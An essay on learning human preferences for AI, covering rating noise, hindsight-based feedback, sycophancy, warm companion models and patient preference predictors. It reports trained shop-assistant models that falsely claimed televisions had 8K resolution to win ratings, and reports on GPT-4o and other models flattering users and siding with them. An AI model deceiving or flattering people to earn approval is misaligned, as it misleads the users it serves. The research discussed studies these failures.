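A wrong assumption about someone's biases can be worse than none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student was too optimistic, but a model that explained everything by impatience might imply that the student enjoys writing at night. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the biases from data. They still had to assume either that people choose nearly optimally or that the researcher already knows what people want in some of the tasks. In simulations, learning the biases improved accuracy a little, but the approximations it required reduced accuracy by more.

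*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still working out how to get what they want. If we assume only that their mistakes become negligible in the long run, we can infer from their behaviour their favourite action in each situation, but not how they rank the others. Inferring more requires a stronger assumption, such as noisy rationality, but a perfectly noisy-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option.

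### Inferring motives from what people do

Recent methods use language models for more of this work. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses GPT-4o to suggest possible preferences and estimate how likely each would make the person's actions. The method can then account for the fact that someone who eats at the only restaurant in a small town may not like the food. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of a model linking beliefs and goals to actions, and *MindZero* (2026) updates its guesses as the person acts, so that an assistant can offer help before the user asks. Such methods still need a planner. When a language model supplies the planner, the normative assumptions probably come from the human writing the model was trained on, which may be why its guesses sound sensible.

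In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for motives that people may not have noticed in themselves. Their software takes screenshots of a person's computer for several days. A language model describes what the person did, groups the descriptions into possible motives, then groups those into broader ones. One man knew that he checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in coding competitions and his peers' salaries, but had never connected these habits. The software suggested that he judged himself by comparison with others.

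Nine people rated 174 statements about themselves, some from this system and some from an earlier one that mostly reports facts. On a scale from −3 to 3, this system's statements scored 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, compared with −0.37 for the earlier system's. They scored lower for accuracy, 1.30 compared with 1.72, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate test, 12 people judged that an assistant using the inferred motives made suggestions that were just as useful and better addressed their underlying needs.

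The person therefore judges the software. Her answer counts as an error if she rejects a true but unwelcome statement, and as a success if she accepts a vague one that would fit almost anybody. Mixing in statements about other participants would show how often people accept such vague statements.

In one participant's case, the software made the kind of judgment that observation can't support. The software detected that he spent time cooking with friends that he could have spent on research, and its output implied that this was a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but not that anything was wrong. The screenshots were equally consistent with a researcher who gives in to distraction and a man who likes cooking with his friends.

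### Which evidence has authority?

Another reply is to collect evidence other than choices. The economist Amartya Sen was already arguing in the 1970s that we need introspection and discussion as well as observed choices, as *Recommended Selves* (2026) recalls. Suppose the pantry did this with Ruth for a year. (The figures are imaginary.)

| Evidence | What it shows | Evenings in ten on which she should have crisps |
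|---|---|---|
| What she does | She eats crisps on nine | 9 |
| What she says she wants | She would like them on three | 3 |
| What she regrets the next morning | She regrets five of the nine | 4 |
| How she feels while eating | She enjoys all nine and would have enjoyed the tenth | 10 |

A second year of data would make all four rows more precise but would not bring them closer together, so someone has to decide which row to follow. On the plain constitutive reading, it is the first. A defender of informed preferences might choose the second, or the third if Ruth's regret comes from something she learned. Someone who treats choices as evidence of enjoyment would choose the fourth, unless the crisps make her feel worse later.

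Each alternative to relying on choices also has problems. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample of users about what they want and applying the results to similar users. In the pantry example, the survey might show that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of crisps a week, while teenage athletes mostly don't mind. This uses a small number of answers efficiently, but it assumes that considered answers deserve more weight than actions, and people may say what they think they ought to say.

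Limits that people set on themselves seem to be stronger evidence of what they want than their statements, because setting a limit is an action. *Recommended Selves* describes an experiment in which Hunt Allcott and two colleagues let people set limits on their phone use that were difficult to override. They concluded that people use more digital media than they would have chosen in advance. But treating the limits as evidence of what people want gives the earlier choice authority over the later one, even though, as Bernheim and Rangel said, choices about how to choose are still only choices.

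*Before You Scroll Again* tries to predict which social media sessions people will regret, using wearable sensors and the user's situation. A warning based on these predictions could be very useful. But regret depends on memory, and the students who put their hands in cold water remembered the worse trial as the better one. Reports of enjoyment made at the time don't rely on memory, but they would count against Ruth's decision to watch the film about her grandfather's war.

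Developers can still correct many errors without settling any of this. People tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down. Engineers measured this habit with eye-tracking and improved their rankings by allowing for it. The correction is uncontroversial because no plausible theory of welfare implies that a result is better for someone because it is at the top. Most of the pantry's orders are uncontroversial too. Ruth buys the milk, says she wants it, enjoys it and never regrets it. The pantry could order the milk on its own and ask her about the crisps, although asking would already treat her stated preference as decisive.

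## What do people's ratings of AI answers measure?

Unlike the smart pantry, which had to infer what Ruth wanted from what she ate, chatbot developers can ask people which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF relies on their responses. Asking may avoid the inversion problem, because people comparing answers have time to think and face no immediate temptation. But most people will answer a question even if they had no opinion before they were asked.

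PRISM is a dataset of survey answers, chatbot conversations and ratings of the chatbots' replies from 1,500 people. One participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, and each time the chatbot said hello back and offered to help. The participant scored the same reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use cases like this to argue that many ratings may not reflect a preference. They think developers should find out whether ratings reflect preferences before arguing about how to combine the ratings of people who disagree.

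### Answers without opinions

Political scientists have known about this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions months apart. The two sets of answers were barely related on several issues, according to Ghafouri and colleagues' summary of his findings. Many people seem to have answered without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. These answers, which survey researchers call non-attitudes, don't predict what people do. Offering "don't know" as an option can dramatically change a survey's results.

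Other people have relevant information but haven't formed a preference. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Typically they chose a good chance of a small win, but asked for more money to give up a small chance of a large win. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. If people were reporting a fixed ranking, choosing and pricing would produce the same order. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. Naming a price presumably makes them think about the size of the prize.

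Suppose Ruth is rating two answers to a question about headaches. When she compares them side by side, she picks the short one because the long one looks tedious. When she scores each out of 100, she gives the long one a higher score because it covers more causes. She is sincere both times, but a developer who trains a chatbot on comparisons like hers would end up with a terser chatbot than a developer who trains on scores like hers.

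Developers can't use a reward model to distinguish constructed preferences, non-attitudes and firm preferences if each person rates an answer only once. Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 75 pick A. At least three kinds of group could have produced this result. Developers could find out which one did by asking everyone again, as long as the raters had forgotten their first choices.

| The raters | Share who give the same answer again |
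|---|---|
| All lean towards A and pick it three times in four | 62.5% |
| Half firmly prefer A, and half have no opinion and guess | 75% |
| Three-quarters firmly prefer A, and a quarter firmly prefer B | 100% |

In the second group, the votes for B all come from people who don't care, and in the third they come from people who really want something else. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a weak preference like the first group's can be worth training on, but they point out that the most widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same answer twice.

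### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a real preference. A rater should score the same item similarly on different days, score it similarly when only the wording changes, give the same answer regardless of the order of the options, and respond consistently to items that raise the same issue. They then sort responses into four types, which they illustrate with 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart.

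| Type of response | Example | Share of the 44 cases | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 32% | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the question, rated 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen the raters |
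| Genuine preference, not yet settled | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | 2% | Train on it |

These percentages cover only ratings that had already proved inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The sorting also depends on the researchers' judgment. They classed every inconsistency about generic content, such as a greeting, as a non-attitude because they thought it gave people nothing to prefer. But PRISM participants often scored several chatbots' replies side by side, so a participant could give the same greeting 100 next to a rude reply and 50 next to a warmer one. That participant would have a preference, even though the scores mean little outside those comparisons.

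Raters can also pass all four tests and still mislead a developer. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may still rate answers consistently. The developer will then mistake a difference in how they understood the question for a difference in what they want.

The evidence that wording affects ratings is clearer. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to a blander request for much the same thing.

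More consistent raters also rated the requests as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. This shows that a safety dataset can depend heavily on who the raters are, but not that the remaining raters were right, since someone who gives every request 95 will never be inconsistent. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes, especially if few people had rated each request. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve the resulting model.

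These verdicts are about whether requests could harm anyone, not about what the rater wants for their own life. Neither side of the debate about welfare thinks that sabotaging a reactor becomes harmless because a rater scored it 0. But many ratings of answers supposedly record what the rater wants. If those ratings are non-attitudes or constructed preferences, it is hard to defend either the view that they define what is good for the rater or the view that they estimate it.

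If ratings are only evidence of what is good for people, a rating with no opinion behind it is only error, and averaging won't remove that error if raters all tend to pick the longer answer because it looks more impressive. A constructed preference, which a rater forms in response to the question, does contain some evidence, but to use it a developer has to know which way of asking makes people consider what matters for their welfare.

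On the constitutive reading, neither of two greetings is better for Ruth if she has no preference between them, which is quite plausible. Constructed preferences are a bigger problem for this reading. If the short answer about headaches is better for her when she compares the two and the long one is better for her when she scores them, the developer decides what is good for her by choosing which question to ask. A constitutive theorist could follow Bernheim and Rangel, who reached no verdict on the mug when people's valuations conflicted, but a reward model has to give every answer a score.

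### Rating advice before it has consequences

When one answer is clearly better than another, most raters probably have a real preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They may still prefer the wrong answer, because people usually rate advice before they see how it works out.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* using a simulated shop. They trained small language models as shop assistants, while a larger model played the customer and rated the service. The customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see the details of the three available televisions, so the customer has to ask. Buying a television without 8K scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying one with 8K scores up to 1, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest one with 8K.

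When customers rated an AI shop assistant at the end of the conversation, it learned to get high ratings while giving bad advice. Average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average score for the purchase fell to −0.71. The trained assistants would claim that televisions without 8K resolution had it.

The researchers' alternative is to collect the rating after a simulation of what happens next:

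1. The chatbot advises a customer, who decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A model that predicts consequences simulates the outcome, such as the customer finding out that the television isn't 8K. It can do this without seeing what the chatbot said.
3. A judge who knows the outcome compares two such episodes and picks the better one.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these preferences.

A false claim can change what the customer expects but not what the simulation produces, so it no longer raises the rating. With this method, the same assistant's average satisfaction was only 0.41, but the average score for purchases rose to 0.18. The purchase score still reached 0.12 when the shop assistant's own small model ran the simulation, so the method can work even when the simulated outcomes are somewhat inaccurate.

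Liang and colleagues also prove that a judge with more hindsight comes closer to the verdict of someone who has seen every consequence. Suppose that the value of each step after the advice lies within a range of width *w*, and that each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, where *γ* is less than 1. If the judge sees the first *N* steps, then the steps the judge doesn't see can change the difference in value between two episodes by at most

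*largest error = w × γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)*

This is the sum of everything that could still happen after step *N*, and it shrinks quickly as *N* grows. The theorem also assumes that the judge is noisily rational, so the chance of picking the better episode depends on the difference in value in the same way as Ruth's chance of eating crisps does. If *w* is 1, *γ* is 0.9 and the true difference is 1, a judge who saw everything would pick the better episode 73% of the time.

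| Steps of hindsight | Largest error | Chance of picking the better episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | Anywhere from 0% to 100% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 11% to 98% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 48% to 89% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 72% to 74% |

The theorem deals only with consequences that the judge hasn't seen yet. It assumes that the judge weighs the visible ones correctly, apart from random lapses. But the students in the cold-water experiment had experienced both trials in full, and most still chose to repeat the worse one.

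In a study of 200 people, each participant received a requirement, questioned one of two chatbots, and decided whether to buy something. Participants then rated the chatbot. After that, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
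|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots, although one was far better for the customer. These ratings look wrong when judged by whether people got what they had set out to buy, at a good price. A defender of the constitutive reading can accept this criterion, because the customers themselves wanted 8K. They believed a false claim and rated the chatbot accordingly. Norma made the same kind of mistake when she took the box of pears because she misremembered what was in it.

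### Wanting the truth and missing the errors

Raters outside an artificial shop often never learn that an answer was wrong. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read the instructions that PRISM's participants had written for an ideal AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants. No more than 23% asked for any other single quality.

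The researchers then checked a random sample of 50 conversations. They found 12 replies that made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. In two cases, a user picked the option with the most mistakes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that people who want truthful AI may therefore be making it less truthful without knowing it.

This could well be happening, but two cases are very weak evidence for it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also don't show that either user had asked for truthfulness. If the two were typical of PRISM's participants, there is about a one in four chance that neither had asked for it.

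The criterion here is factual accuracy. A constitutive theorist can again reply that people who want accurate answers but pick inaccurate ones have failed to get what they want. Those people may also have had good reasons for their choice, since an answer with an extra error could still be clearer or more useful.

This reply doesn't cover everyone. One participant asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and considered the factually correct replies propaganda. If the choices people would make when informed define what is good for them, a developer could discount that preference because it rests on a false belief, but if their actual choices define it, the developer should give the participant the answer they wanted. Participants also disagreed about what truthfulness involves. Some wanted expert consensus, while others wanted facts that people don't like to hear, and a single reward model can't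 easily satisfy both.

### Flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The company began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered people too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Users' ratings were partly responsible for the flattery. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as explaining that the update added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

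*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off" before its release, but that the company released it because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Both the A/B tests and the thumbs ratings favoured a model that many people soon complained about.

OpenAI's new criterion was still based on preferences, since it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Someone who thinks people's choices define what is good for them could even count the episode as a success, because people tried the new model, disliked it and got the old one back. A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked a particular reply. They may not want a model that always replies that way, just as we can enjoy every compliment from a friend without wanting the friend to compliment everything we do.

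But this defence relies on people noticing the flattery and minding it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often prefer it. The 11 models tested, which were leading models of the time, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

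Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that the researchers had set up either to take their side or not to. People whose AI took their side were 25% more convinced afterwards that they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that these people also rated the AI's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained an AI on their ratings would probably make it more flattering.

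The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined they had written one of the Reddit posts. In one experiment, people who read a flattering reply felt 62% more in the right and were 28% less willing to make amends. It made no significant difference whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or whether participants thought a person had written it.

In those two experiments, the ratings look wrong when judged against the forum's verdict. The conversations about real conflicts had no such verdict, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous situations, so some participants may have been in the right. The other criterion is willingness to make amends, which is good for the other person but not necessarily for the participant. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so we don't know whether anyone lost a friend.

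Someone who believes that people's choices define what is good for them can therefore accept these results and still say that the flattering replies were better for the people who preferred them. The replies would be objectionable for their effect on others, just as a loud party can be good for the host and bad for the neighbours.

An informed-preference theorist may disagree, because the AI more strongly affected people who thought it was objective. They seem to have mistaken flattery for an impartial opinion. A participant might value the AI's support less if she learned that it would have supported the other person just as warmly. Researchers could test this by showing participants the AI's advice to the other person before asking for a rating.

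Hindsight might not correct these ratings the way it did in the shop. If an AI convinces someone that she has nothing to apologise for, she may look back a year later and be glad she never apologised.

### Liking an AI less and wanting it more

Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences of a conversation, but researchers can also wait for the real ones. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of the openly available language model Llama-3.1-70B, whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity in precise amounts.

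In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to talk about either emotional topics or politics. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and returned a month later for a final survey.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. It shrank about equally because people tired of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, and because they got used to the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19. People never found the warm versions significantly more helpful.

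Their attachment to the AI grew in the meantime. Those with a warm version were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month, with much of the increase in the final week, when they were about to lose the AI. They also became more interested in future AI companionship, by about 6 points, whereas a single conversation had no significant effect on this interest a month later. But people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, and this change was faster with the warm versions.

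Over the month, 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of wanting from liking, which is also seen in addiction. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version of the AI rather than a cold one, one more person would show this pattern.

The warm versions had no detectable effect on people's health. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, the difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (margin of error 0.05). On loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 in favour of the warm versions (margin of error 0.06). The trial was therefore large enough to rule out all but small benefits or harms, at least over a month.

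At the end of the month, people who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who had discussed politics. They did about as well as people who had talked about emotional topics only once, so the conversations may just have used up time they could have spent better. But Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so the second comparison is less reliable.

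People's later ratings and the measures of health both count against the first day's ratings. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers who rely on short-term preferences will overestimate how much people like a warm AI in the long run. This is true of the size of the preference, but a preference label that recorded only which version people liked better would still have been correct on average, because people still found the warm versions more engaging on the last day. The size of the preference matters if a developer has to give up something else, such as accuracy, to make the AI warmer.

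A defender of the constitutive reading could also point out that people got the AI they preferred with no measurable harm to their health. Their growing attachment to it is harder to defend. On the plain version of the theory, the AI becomes better for someone as she wants it more, even if she enjoys it less and feels less understood. On the evidential reading, her stronger desire may be a poor guide to her welfare, because she enjoys the AI less.

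Developers who follow people's ratings could easily end up creating this kind of attachment. The moderately warm version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. By the researchers' measure, the median model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the ordinary Llama model to the moderately warm one.

### Limiting how AI changes preferences

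Kirk's participants finished with different preferences from the ones they started with, as did the people who confided in ChatGPT for a month in Shi and colleagues' study. This is a problem for any developer who trains AI to satisfy people's preferences, because an AI that can also change those preferences can score well by making people easier to please.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that developers should govern how AI systems change people's preferences as well as how well the systems satisfy them. Their name for the proposal refers to the idea that people construct preferences as they interact with the world. The AI would try to improve an estimate of the person's well-being, but only within five limits:

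- Inner coherence: the AI should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and her longer-term goals and values.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
- Bounded influence: the AI should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- Epistemic integrity: the AI should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
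- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

To apply the third limit, a developer would compare the preferences a person is likely to have after using the AI with those she would have had under some baseline:

*influence at time t = distance between her expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline*

Total influence over the whole period must stay within a budget, and influence at any one time must stay under a cap. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Kirk's warm versions increased people's interest in AI companionship by about 6 points compared with the cold ones. But interest peaked with the moderately warm version, so the warmest version reduced interest compared with that one. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline will vary, and suggest that for educational software it might be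 a human tutor.

Some of the limits work only together. An AI that gradually made someone prefer its company to other people's could pass the test of reflective endorsement, because she would later approve of the change. The limit on influence is meant to prevent such changes, but it could also prevent ones that most people would welcome, such as losing a craving for cigarettes. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that addiction and discrimination may call for more intervention.

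Flattery would also be difficult to rule out, because Kanwal and Tran apply the limit of epistemic integrity only to factual errors, not to moral disagreements. The limit would forbid a chatbot from telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't, but not from telling someone that she was right not to apologise.

So far Kanwal and Tran have only sketched the proposal, without specifying how to measure preferences or how large the budget should be. They do explain why a simpler rule, which Carroll and colleagues had considered, won't work. It would allow an AI to act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. The rule avoids having to decide which preferences count, but it is so strict that the AI would often have to do nothing.

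Kanwal and Tran's target is a person's "true experienced well-being", which they take to include both flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. They think it can't be observed directly and an AI must estimate it from what people say and do, so their proposal fits the evidential reading better. But a limit on influence is more important under the constitutive reading, which by itself provides no way to tell whether a change in someone's preferences is an improvement. A budget for influence would at least restrict such changes, but whoever sets the budget can't rely only on the person's preferences, because those are what the AI may change.

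## If a model predicts better, does the person's own word still count?

In the imaginary contest over 100 pairs of films, the model picked the film Ruth enjoyed more 80 times, and Ruth picked it 70 times. If her welfare is her enjoyment, the model predicts which film is good for her better than she does, but that doesn't mean it should choose what she watches.

### Knowing best and having the right to decide

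When we say that Ruth has authority over her own life, we may mean that she is the best source on what is good for her, or that she has the right to decide. If a model predicts what is good for her more accurately than she does, she is no longer the best source, but medical practice suggests that her right to decide doesn't depend on being the best source. A surgeon usually knows far more than a patient about how an operation will turn out, and may know more about how patients feel a year later. But according to *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, doctors should be guided by the wishes of adults who are capable of deciding. Knowing more gives the surgeon a reason to explain the operation, but no right to perform it on someone who refuses. Sugden's case for keeping people's options open doesn't depend on their choosing well either.

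A paternalist, who would override people's choices for their own good, can reply that the right to decide has always rested partly on the assumption that people know best what is good for them. We let adults run their own lives largely because outsiders who interfere tend to make things worse. If a model were reliably right, that reason would disappear, and respecting a bad choice would mean letting someone come to a harm we could foresee and prevent. We would pull a pedestrian back from a bus without asking whether he had a right to step out, so the paternalist can ask why we shouldn't also stop someone from taking a job that will make her miserable.

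The pedestrian hasn't seen the bus and there is no time to warn him, but there is time to tell the woman with the job offer what the model predicts. The paternalist therefore needs a case in which she understands the prediction and still wants the job. She may be ignoring good evidence, or she may have a reason that the model doesn't include, as Ruth did when she chose the film about her grandfather's war.

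How much the paternalist could gain by overriding people depends on what they do with good advice. Ruth and the model disagreed on 20 pairs of films, and the model was right about 15 of them. Suppose she sees its prediction before she chooses. (These figures are imaginary too.)

| Who decides when they disagree | Pairs in which Ruth gets the film she enjoys more |
|---|---|
| Ruth, without seeing the prediction | 70 |
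| Ruth, who switches in 3 of the 15 pairs where the model is right and 1 of the 5 where it is wrong | 72 |
| Ruth, who switches in 12 of the 15 and 1 of the 5 | 81 |
| The model | 80 |

Advice works better than compulsion if Ruth can usually tell when the model is wrong about her, but it achieves very little if she is stubborn. The reluctance to rely on the joke recommender suggests that many people are stubborn. The paternalist's case is strongest when a mistake would be disastrous and the person refuses to look at the evidence, even though she accepts the criterion the model uses. It is hard to believe that her right to decide outweighs the harm in such a case, however great. But the model's accuracy doesn't determine how much harm that right outweighs, and whoever controlled the model would also have power over people when it was wrong.

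### Patients who can't speak for themselves

Some people can't exercise their right to decide, so someone else has to predict what they would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

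A surrogate, usually a relative, decides for a patient like S. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards for these decisions. Substituted judgment means choosing what the patient would have chosen, while the best-interests standard means choosing what most promotes her overall well-being. American surrogates are supposed to use substituted judgment, but they aren't very good at it.

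Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize their review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a major stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* puts their accuracy at 79% in scenarios about the patient's current health and 58% in scenarios about dementia. It made no difference whether the patient had chosen the surrogate or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Surrogates may be relying partly on their own values. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that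 these values seem to influence what surrogates recommend for patients with dementia.

Surrogates do better than chance, though *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes them as no more reliable than that. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the margin of error on surrogates' 68% accuracy runs from 63% to 72%. A better comparison is with a rule that ignores who the patient is. Shalowitz and colleagues tested one that predicts that everyone wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that nobody wants it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could apply the rule, which were probably easier than average, it was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%.

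Two ways of predicting patients' wishes can be equally accurate but wrong about different patients. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 20 would want it. A rule that predicts refusal for everyone is right about 80 patients but wrong about everyone who would want the treatment. Surrogates who are right four times in five about each group are also right about 80 patients, including 16 of the 20 who would want the treatment. If the treatment keeps people alive, following the rule would let all 20 die against their wishes.

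### Predicting a patient's wishes

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more fine-grained patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various scenarios. A statistical model would then estimate a patient's wishes from the answers of similar people.

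Critics objected that such a predictor, even if accurate, would not respect the patient's autonomy. The philosopher Stephen John argues that decisions for S should rest only on reasons and evidence she would have considered herself. S presumably would not have decided to refuse tube feeding on the grounds that most women of 26 would.

This objection confuses the reasons for a preference with the evidence that someone has it. If Ruth's sister liked a film, Ruth's friends can infer that Ruth will like it too, even though her sister's opinion is not one of her reasons for liking it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply similarly in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that if we want to respect Grandpa's autonomy, it helps to know whether he would want treatment, even if we don't understand why.

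*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two ideas of autonomy that explain some of the disagreement. If autonomy means making an informed decision oneself, S can't regain it through a prediction or through her husband's guess. If autonomy means that decisions fit her preferences, a more accurate prediction serves it better.

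Patients may also care about who decides. S might have cared more about having her husband decide than about whether she got the tube. If so, following an accurate prediction about the tube over his objection would go against the wish that mattered more to her.

In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor meant to answer both worries. They would further train a language model on text by or about the patient, such as her emails, medical records and answers to health questionnaires. The resulting model, a medical version of a digital twin, would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want other people to decide for her, and how strongly she would hold each preference.

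Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that this extra training is not useful. If S wrote about what she would want, her family should read what she wrote. If she didn't, the model will rely on patterns from other people's writing, and its answer may still sound like her. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that finds relevant passages and shows them word for word, with the date and context, so that the family can see whether S was joking or wrote the passage ten years ago.

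When a patient has left a clear statement, Marchegiani is surely right. Earp and colleagues imagine a system that supports its prediction with an email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. The family would do better to see the email. But S may have left only weak clues. Perhaps she never mentioned life support, but often wrote about her faith, her grandmother's last years and her dread of depending on others. A search tool could find these passages, but her family would still have to infer what she would say about tube feeding, and surrogates get such inferences wrong about a third of the time. A model might do better, but nobody knows yet, because Earp and colleagues had not finished a prototype by April 2026.

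*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) is the closest thing to a test. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographics, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did, with up to 70.6% accuracy. Earp and colleagues note that the developers included Starke and Jox, who had earlier criticized the personalised proposal.

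Predicting better than the partners is an achievement, but 70.6% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how evenly people were divided on resuscitation. If 65% of them wanted it, guessing "yes" every time would be right 65% of the time. The models also used survey answers, so the result doesn't show that a language model could learn a patient's wishes from her emails.

### Accurate about wishes, not about welfare

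All these accuracy figures compare predictions with what people say they would want in a hypothetical scenario. Earp and colleagues explain why a better criterion is hard to find. Nobody can ask a patient who has lost the capacity to answer. If she dies, she can never confirm the decision, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Preferences also change without such an illness. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their treatment preferences unpredictably, so even a patient's own earlier statement may be out of date.

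What a patient would say is the right thing to predict for substituted judgment, but it may not be for the best-interests standard. Healthy people tend to overlook how much they would adapt to a disability, so a patient may refuse in advance a treatment that would leave her with a life she would enjoy. A model that predicted her answer perfectly would repeat her mistake. To find out how she would fare, researchers would need reports from people living with the condition.

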